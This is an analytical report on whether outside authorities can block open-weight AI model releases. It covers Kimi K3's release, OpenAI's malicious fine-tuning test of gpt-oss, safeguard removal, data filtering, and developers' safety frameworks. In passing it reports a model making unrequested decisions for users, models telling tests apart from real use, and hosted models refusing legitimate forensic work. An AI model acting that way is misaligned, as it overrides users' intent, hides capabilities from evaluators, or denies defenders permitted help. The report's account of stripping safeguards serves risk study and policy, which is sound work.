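# Binding Gates on Open-Weight AI Model Releases by Western and Non-Western Developers

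## Open-weight releases and what a binding gate on them would need

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are publicly available for download. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, study, alter and share such a model without going through its developer. Release is also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. A government that fears a particular model could be misused must therefore block its release beforehand or accept it afterwards. Whether any rule, agency or agreement can block releases by developers in the United States, Europe and China depends partly on law and partly on how models are released.

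### Weights and who holds them

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first and largest phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

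Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights through a shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw network into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can also use it to adapt the model to medical notes or a minority language, or to undo the refusals. The newsletter aicentral, in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, puts a light fine-tune at a few hours on one high-end chip, though the largest models need far more hardware.

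All this spending produces a file that fits on a consumer hard drive. Kimi K3, the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a four-bit format, according to the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). The weights therefore take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, or a little more.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted model, either on a website or through software that sends requests to a programming interface (an API), and the computation happens on servers that the developer or another company runs. The host sees the traffic and can filter requests, swap in a corrected model overnight, close an account or end the service. This means a host can recall a model. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in 2026, aicentral noted that every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop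 working.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from fully secret to fully public. At the first level, no outsider can use the model. At the next three, outsiders can use it inside a single app, send it requests from their own software, or fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The fifth level is downloadable weights. The last two add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a thesis at Tsinghua University, draws a red line between the fourth level and the fifth. Up to the fourth level, the developer can still update filters, revoke access or switch the system off, but it can do none of these things to a downloaded copy that somebody else holds.

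"Open-source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", although headlines use the two interchangeably. An open-source release includes the training data and code, on terms that put few limits on reuse. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, meets that description. Kimi K3 does not, since NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model lists the size of the training data and the method of collecting it as undisclosed. Keeping the data private does little to reduce the danger, because a person needs only the weights to run or misuse a model, but it makes it much harder for a gate's outside reviewers to find out what the model has learned.

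Users also want open-weight models largely because the developer no longer controls them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company whose website is a main channel for sharing models. The response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The commercial hosted models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team then analyzed the events with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own servers, so no outside model provider saw the evidence. A gate that held back the wrong model would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

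### Kimi K3 from training to copies

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened hosted access the same day and promised to release the full weights by 27 July. The developer's control over the model decreased in stages.

| Step | Date for Kimi K3 | Monitoring of use | Updating | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Before 16 July | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Hosted access | From 16 July | Complete | Complete | Complete |
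| Upload of the weights | 27 July | Only on Moonshot's own service | Elsewhere, only if the operator agrees | Until the first outside download finishes |
| Copies on other sites | Within days | None | Only if the operator agrees | None |
| Modified versions | Any time after upload | None | Only if the modifier agrees | None |

During training and testing, the developer can retrain the model, shelve it or delete it. In its announcement, Moonshot published scores for coding, office work, vision and reasoning but reported no tests for misuse. It disclosed one fault, which it called "excessive proactiveness". When Kimi K3 meets a small problem or an ambiguous instruction, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot advised writing tighter instructions.

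A fault of that kind is manageable while the model runs only on the company's servers, because one correction reaches every user at once. Moonshot could also refuse access to new users. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It would have no such control over people who downloaded the weights.

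Hugging Face's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), gave the upload date in advance and showed 230 people waiting with almost two days to go. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirmed that the weights went up on 27 July, with a technical report and some of the software that Moonshot had used for training. As people began to run their own copies, Moonshot could no longer monitor that use, because the requests no longer passed through it. The company can publish a less impulsive version, but operators can ignore it. Moonshot could recall the weights only until the first outsider finished downloading them, and 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours on a one-gigabit connection.

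NVIDIA carried Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* in its catalogue, and Dell's hub offered it for Dell servers. Two days after the release, another user's page on Hugging Face carried the model card, apparently as part of a re-upload. If Moonshot had deleted its own page that week, those other copies would have stayed up. Bengio and colleagues call removal by hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual users. However, a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or already has one on a disk.

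Modified versions make an open-weight model even harder to control. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models) observed of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. Few of them need the skill to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The paper describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can reverse the release.

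A model's size does limit who can run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI computation needs, and Commey concludes that for people without such equipment, "downloadable" is still far from "usable". But a company that owns such a cluster can offer the model to the public, with whatever filters it chooses or none, so users do not need the hardware themselves. Although the hardware requirement gives nobody control over the file, it leaves a modest point of control after publication, because the operators of the very largest models are, for now, fairly few and fairly visible.

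### Who could have said no

Kimi K3 was announced eleven days before its weights were due, which is more notice than developers give for most releases. Of the five releases Commey compared, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss all came out on the day they were announced. OpenAI deliberately waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish its largest version. During Kimi K3's eleven days, outsiders could already use the model, and they knew when its weights would appear and on which web page.

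Moonshot could have called the release off. Other developers have at least delayed a release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners examine its later model GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Z.AI itself decided to delay the release and when to end the delay.

Hugging Face could have declined to host the file. Moonshot would then have lost its most convenient distribution channel and some publicity. But the model's page also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, so users would probably have downloaded the file there instead.

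CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published preliminary results before the weights came out. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if given instructions and initial access to the network. These results are middling and might not have justified refusing the release. The agencies warned people about the model, but neither had the authority to block it.

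The US Treasury had more leverage. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on 21 July. Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, describes a second threat, placement on the Entity List, which generally cuts a company off from advanced American technology. Both were threats to punish a company later, and they concerned how it had trained its model. US officials alleged that Moonshot had used distillation, training on the outputs of American models without permission. No federal rule prohibited publishing these weights on grounds of danger. Moonshot had a lot to lose, since it was preparing a Hong Kong share listing and had a reported valuation of about $50 billion, but it still published on schedule.

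That leaves China, which has the most direct control over the company and its staff. Its rules for public AI services require providers to complete security assessments and filings, but, as Commey notes, they give no power to recall copies abroad. The local authorities also showed no reluctance about the launch, which the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated on 18 July in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

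So the only party that demonstrably could have stopped the upload wanted it to happen. Zhang finds the same gap more generally, noting that government bodies in the United States and Britain have acknowledged restrictions on open-weight release as among the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them.

### Six tests of a binding gate

A binding gate is a rule that lets someone other than the developer refuse or delay a release before publication, and enforce that decision. An authority that approves 99 of every 100 models still operates a binding gate if the one it refuses stays unpublished. Such a gate requires six things.

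The first is a *trigger*, fixed in advance so that the developer and the authority both know which models the rule covers. It might be the amount of computation used in training, or a score on a test of dangerous skills. Without one, authorities have to improvise every intervention, as Washington did in July 2026. Choosing a good trigger is hard. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, since fine-tuning may bring out more capability than the developer demonstrated. Commey objects to relying on capability alone, because two equally capable models may deserve different decisions if an equivalent of only one is already available.

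The second test is *timing*, and the dates above make it harder to meet. If developers announce a model and publish its weights on the same day, a review that starts with the announcement is too late. The review has to start at an earlier point, such as the end of training or a compulsory notice of intent, and the developer has to hold the weights until it receives a decision.

The third requirement is *outside review*, in which someone other than the developer examines the evidence. This review is weak if an official reads only the developer's summary, because the developer chooses what goes into it. Tse and colleagues argue that a proper audit of an open-weight model needs full access to the weights, because an attacker will have that access. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 did qualify as outside review, but they covered only cyber skills.

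The reviewer, or an authority acting on the review, then needs the *power to refuse* a release, or at least to delay it. Whether the gate works also depends heavily on what happens when the deadline passes with no decision. If silence counts as approval, an agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines will approve releases by default.

Fifth, the *sanction* has to outweigh the gain from releasing anyway. Suppose a developer expects to gain G from a forbidden release, faces a penalty F and puts the chance of having to pay it at p. On money alone, the rule deters the developer only if p × F is greater than G. If the gain is $500 million and the chance of paying is 50%, the penalty must exceed $1 billion. Because released weights can't be recalled the way cars or medicines can, the penalty works only by deterring the release, and a fine that would be adequate for a recallable product may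 be far too small.

The sixth test is *reach* over both the developer and the distribution channel. If a rule binds Hugging Face but not Moonshot, Moonshot can upload the model to another site. An employee could still post the file from home if the rule covers only the company. Theft would also bypass the gate. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

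A measure has to pass all six to be a binding gate, because a developer determined to publish can exploit a single gap. A measure that passes only five can still be useful, since it may slow a release or embarrass a developer into caution.

### Measures that resemble a gate

Several familiar kinds of regulation can be mistaken for gates. To show the difference, each case below applies a different law to an invented company, Alder. Alder has built a model, Alder-5, that gives unusually good help with dangerous virology, and it intends to publish the weights.

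Under a disclosure duty, Alder must publish its safety policy and a summary of its test results. It complies in full by posting a 90-page document on Monday, with the virology finding on page 61, and uploading the weights on Tuesday. Researchers now know what to worry about, which is a benefit, but so does anyone else who reads the finding.

A testing duty comes closer to a binding gate. Suppose the law requires Alder to commission an independent laboratory to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. The laboratory finds the results alarming and sends its report to Alder and the ministry. Alder can still publish the model, because the law requires a test but sets no pass mark. A clause forbidding publication until the ministry approves would add the missing power to refuse, and the duty would then be a gate if it also had an adequate sanction and sufficient reach.

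Liability after the fact deters developers through the threat of damages. Alder has $40 million in assets, and its lawyers estimate that a disaster could cost billions. But Alder cannot lose more than it has, so any damages beyond $40 million don't affect its calculation, and it releases the model. Two years later, the victims of an attack sue, and Alder replies that a stranger had modified the model by then. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm from a modified open-weight model. A richer and more cautious firm might have withheld the model, but liability would still have left that decision to the firm.

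Regulators routinely order ordinary products off the market. If a regulator found Alder-5 in breach of national rules a month after release and ordered its removal, Alder could block downloads from that country and the hosting site could hide the page there. A student could still get the file the same day by routing a connection through a neighbouring country. Companies that downloaded the model in the first month may be breaking the law if they keep using it, but that risk would deter a bank far more than a criminal.

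The shutdown order does not prevent a release, although it sounds the most drastic. Alder-5 is still only a hosted model when the regulator, alarmed by reports of misuse, orders Alder to stop operating it. Alder shuts down its servers within the hour. The order covers operating the service but not releasing the weights, so Alder uploads them that night, and by morning other people are running the model.

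## The evidence on which a release could be refused

An authority with the power to refuse Alder-5's release would still need grounds, and the usual safety tests would not provide good ones. In those tests, evaluators send a model dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. That makes sense for a hosted model, because users can only use the version the host runs. For an open-weight model, a reviewer has to assess every version others could make from the released weights, especially the most dangerous one.

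An open-weight model can be modified to be much more dangerous than the version released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version they had retrained scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

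Researchers broadly agree that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). To test for this, the developer trains its own model as a misuser might and measures what the result can do.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, ran the first full test of this kind to inform a major release. They tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the decision: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, OpenAI uses "High"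 for a model that gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The researchers played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. To make the model more skilled, they also trained one version with specialist biology material and web search, and another on hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release the retrained models.

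In biology, the team compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but trailed it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It generally outperformed the open-weight models, and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model on outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

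The cyber training had very little effect. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which brief hacking practice doesn't fix.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. The team also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

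METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss before the release, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. Several of these clearly improved the study, for example by adding training on flawed protocols. But OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, and it never disclosed the score at which a model would count as High. When METR pressed, OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance and did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI tested gpt-oss but not how close the model came to the High threshold.

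A reviewer can use OpenAI's method, but its finding that open-weight models are poor at hacking is also out of date. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released that February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases.

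### What later releases have done

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, another American developer, took a similar approach with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal tests, early access for four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study. For the study, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The paper mentions no training to add skill in biology or hacking, so the test appears to have been milder than OpenAI's.

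*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluation practice, designed largely for hosted models, misses the risks peculiar to open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation", testing that matches those risks. Of the 37 open-weight model families it reviewed, released from 2025 through April 2026, only one fulfilled all the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

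Tse and colleagues suggest varying the amount of testing by model. A release that exceeds the best hosted models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below it would get a simplified evaluation. A gate built on this principle would place little burden on most releases, which is a major advantage. It would still need a quick preliminary test to sort the models. That test would have to include some fine-tuning, because otherwise a developer could qualify for lighter testing with a model that appears weak only because it refuses many requests.

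Even a willing regulator would run into gaps in the science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, grouped under training data, training methods, tests of tampered models, staged release and the tracing of models after publication. Some of them bear directly on a refusal. Nobody can yet predict reliably which capabilities a given body of training data will produce, so a reviewer can't clear a model by inspecting the data. Developers often don't report how much data they filtered. Fine-tuning attacks are also expensive to run, and according to the paper, this is a particular obstacle to evaluating the thousands of models already in circulation.

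### Whether safeguards survive modification

A safeguard that survived retraining would make a release much easier to review, because the reviewer could count it in the developer's favour whatever users did later. Such safeguards are currently scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards in the weights published by Meta, xAI, Z.AI and Alibaba.

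Researchers have tried to add safeguards to models that have already learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" methods try to erase the knowledge, and tamper-resistant training tries to make the model hard to retrain. Both have a poor record. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one small update of the weights). They left a prominent tamper-resistant method out of their own experiments, partly because in earlier tests it had struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

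Their alternative was to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and hostile uses). They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list and, in one version, then used a small classifier to select which of those to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

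The team then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

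This is the best result so far, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against that, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that a person who can find the document can also read it without the model's help. More seriously, they tested factual knowledge with benign stand-in questions, on models far smaller than the leading ones, so they did not measure whether a model would help anyone get further in a laboratory.

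OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, which may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favouring filters that cover a whole scientific field over filters for narrow topics or for attitudes such as toxicity. They leave open whether filtering can work for cyber skills, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

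With enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so they can only make the attack more laborious. At a release gate, a developer's claim to have filtered its training data is therefore a reason to expect a better test result, but it cannot replace the test.

### Marginal risk and absolute capability

If the test shows that a retrained model is dangerous, whether that justifies refusing the release depends on what the danger is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It equals the expected harm with the model published minus the expected harm without it. Nobody can measure either quantity directly, so evaluators compare test scores instead.

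A reviewer could retrain Alder-5, the invented virology model, as an attacker would and score it on a 100-point test. An absolute standard might bar any model that scores 60 or more, while a marginal standard might bar any model that beats the best downloadable rival by more than 5 points. The table also covers a smaller version of Alder-5 and a change in the market in May, when a competitor publishes a model that scores 66.

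| Model and date | Score | Best downloadable rival | Absolute standard | Marginal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-5, March | 68 | 45 | Refuse | Refuse (23 points ahead) |
| Alder-5, June | 68 | 66 | Refuse | Allow (2 points ahead) |
| Alder-5 Small, March | 55 | 45 | Allow | Refuse (10 points ahead) |

Alder-5 is the same file in March and June, but under the marginal standard its release becomes acceptable because another developer published first. This result is defensible, since by June a would-be attacker can download the rival and refusing Alder-5 would mostly inconvenience honest users. The argument against it is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Wallace and colleagues, who gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, still warn developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small increases could make open-weight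 models dangerous without any single release standing out.

The smaller model presents the opposite problem. It scores well below the danger threshold, but a marginal standard would still block it because it outperforms the weak models it is compared with. A sensible authority would probably require both a high score and a clear lead before refusing a release, but it would then have to allow Alder-5's release in June.

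Marginal risk also depends on a baseline that the parties can dispute. Zhang observes that these comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated those rivals' worst-case capabilities. If the same retraining raised the score of Alder's competitor from 66 to 72, Alder-5 would go from 2 points ahead to 4 points behind. A release can also add risk by making existing harmful capabilities easier to use. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's customisability and its handling of images and audio might do this.

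### What a refusal could rest on

A reviewer with the weights and enough chips could show today that Alder-5's refusals can be removed, what score a retrained version reaches, and how named rivals do on the same test. No reviewer could show that nobody will ever get more capability out of the model. Wallace and colleagues list several things they did not fully try, including larger training sets, better tools and further pre-training on the material OpenAI had filtered out. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

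Whether a release can be refused therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A high score may be enough for refusal if the authority must show danger, but few of the most capable models would pass if the developer had to show safety. Zhang notes that Anthropic, after extensive evaluation, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still monitor that model because it was hosted.

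Time is a smaller difficulty. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, but the model had roughly one four-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. OpenAI allowed nearly three weeks just to act on its reviewers' advice. A well-equipped agency with the developer's cooperation would probably need several weeks per model. Rival models can come out in the meantime. SecureBio left Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking out of its comparison because both were released after it had finished its analysis.

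If the authority refused Alder-5 in June because it scored 68 points, Alder's lawyers could challenge the decision on many grounds, starting with why the threshold is 60. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. The decision would be even harder to defend if the authority relied on holistic judgement, as OpenAI does.

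The lawyers would next challenge the assumptions about the attacker, since few criminals have a million dollars to spend on computing. The authority could reply that a single well-funded team could supply all the others, but it would need to have written that assumption down beforehand, and Zhang finds that developers routinely leave such assumptions unstated. METR points out that OpenAI's own test did not cover the case of a biology start-up heavily retraining the model for legitimate purposes and then publishing the result.

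Alder could also object to the burden of testing. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) addresses that complaint in the context of EU law. According to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the paper's framework weighs what an evaluation reveals against the computing and staff effort it requires and the disruption it causes to deployment. A test costing millions would be easy to justify for a model near the frontier but hard to justify for a university's small one.

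The most damaging objection is that the 68 points measure test performance, from which the authority would have to infer real-world danger. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and some of its results had margins of error several points wide. A 2-point lead over a rival would not hold up under cross-examination, but a 23-point lead might, particularly if a second laboratory had repeated the test and retrained the rival in the same way. Even the larger lead would be only indirect evidence of danger.

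## Developers' own safety frameworks

At present, the company that trained a model usually weighs this evidence itself. Several developers have published safety frameworks that state in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability requires and when the company will hold a model back. The best-known delays to open-weight releases, those of GPT-2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, were all the developers' own decisions, even though a developer is an odd choice of gatekeeper for its own models.

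### OpenAI's rule for deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a "High" threshold and a higher "Critical" threshold for unprecedented dangers. Systems that reach High need "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before they are deployed". If a system reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

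OpenAI's framework has no separate clause on publishing weights, but OpenAI counts a decision to release an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. It also commits to fine-tuning a model during testing if it plans to publish the weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

The general clause is nevertheless strict when applied to open weights. OpenAI lists three arguments that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a model: they cannot get it to help them, the company will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two, because the company can no longer monitor use and everyone has access. That leaves the first, but fine-tuning removes refusals. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data might still be effective after fine-tuning, but if it had worked, the fine-tuned test version would probably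 not have reached High. OpenAI never says so, but on a plain reading of the clause, it cannot publish the weights of a model that it has found to be High in biology or cyberattacks.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots. A strong open-weight model released by a rival since then does not make High harder to reach, so the threshold is much closer to an absolute standard than to a measure of added risk over current models.

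OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, sets a lower bar for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced that risk sufficiently. It considers the model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing those safeguards. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model.

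The company also records why it accepted a risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer correct a mistake and can use the record only to explain it.

### A framework written for open weights

OpenAI's documents apply to open weights mainly by implication, whereas the framework that Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 was designed for them. It accompanies a broader framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, from which it takes "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The companion's own analysis of the added risk from open release covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing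 weights increases that risk.

Four dimensions determine how large a safety margin an open-weight model needs. *Deployment environment* is where the model runs and under what oversight. *Threat source* is whoever or whatever might trigger harm, including human error and the model's own misbehaviour. *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without added safeguards, and *societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threat sources and capability together exceed what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for this and recommends a holistic judgement.

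The first three dimensions explain why thresholds should be lower for open weights. If a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, the company hosting it can notice an account that is probing hundreds of hospitals and close it, but nobody can notice this once the weights are published. Publication also makes the model available all at once to ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The worst case for a reviewer to assess is what the best equipped of them could extract, so a test score that would be tolerable for a hosted model can be too high for a published one.

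Resilience can also work in the other direction, since open weights help defenders too. Tse and colleagues suggest that collective safety work may allow capability thresholds to rise over time. But resilience varies from place to place, while published weights are available everywhere. A model that well-defended banks could cope with could be used the same day against a rural clinic running ten-year-old software. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" but do not say whose resilience should set the limit.

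The assessment places a model in one of three zones. A green model can be released with full open weights, but only if the risk is also broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, release is "suspended or postponed whenever a model crosses domain-specific red lines", pending re-evaluation. If a model turns out to be red after publication, developers can only strengthen the defences around it. The framework also calls for developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, tools or mode of release, so a model cleared for hosting would need retesting before its weights were released.

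The red-zone clause is more explicit about open weights than anything in OpenAI's framework. But the document consists of recommendations and includes no promise from Z.AI to follow them, and no outside body could stop the developer from ending a suspension.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had also staged a release three months earlier. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, but the model had also become much better at exploiting them, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says went beyond what its designers intended. In Z.AI's tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, compared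 with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher, at 78.0% and 76.5%.

According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, access then broadened, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Press reports suggest that these stages overlapped. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that paying subscribers had hosted access on launch day. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI reserved the sensitive exploit features for the vetted partners. The company also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model. The delay therefore kept the full model's weights from the public,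 but people could already use the model.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by eWeek, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Z.AI's delay is therefore a significant precedent, though modest in practice. Z.AI announced at the start that the delay would last two weeks, which suggests that it had already decided to publish the weights. Two weeks is also very little time for defenders. On launch day, Z.AI disclosed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers to write the fixes.

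Opinions differed on how much the delay mattered. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with American and British tests in which Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. These results are weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own tests.

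### Staged and tiered release

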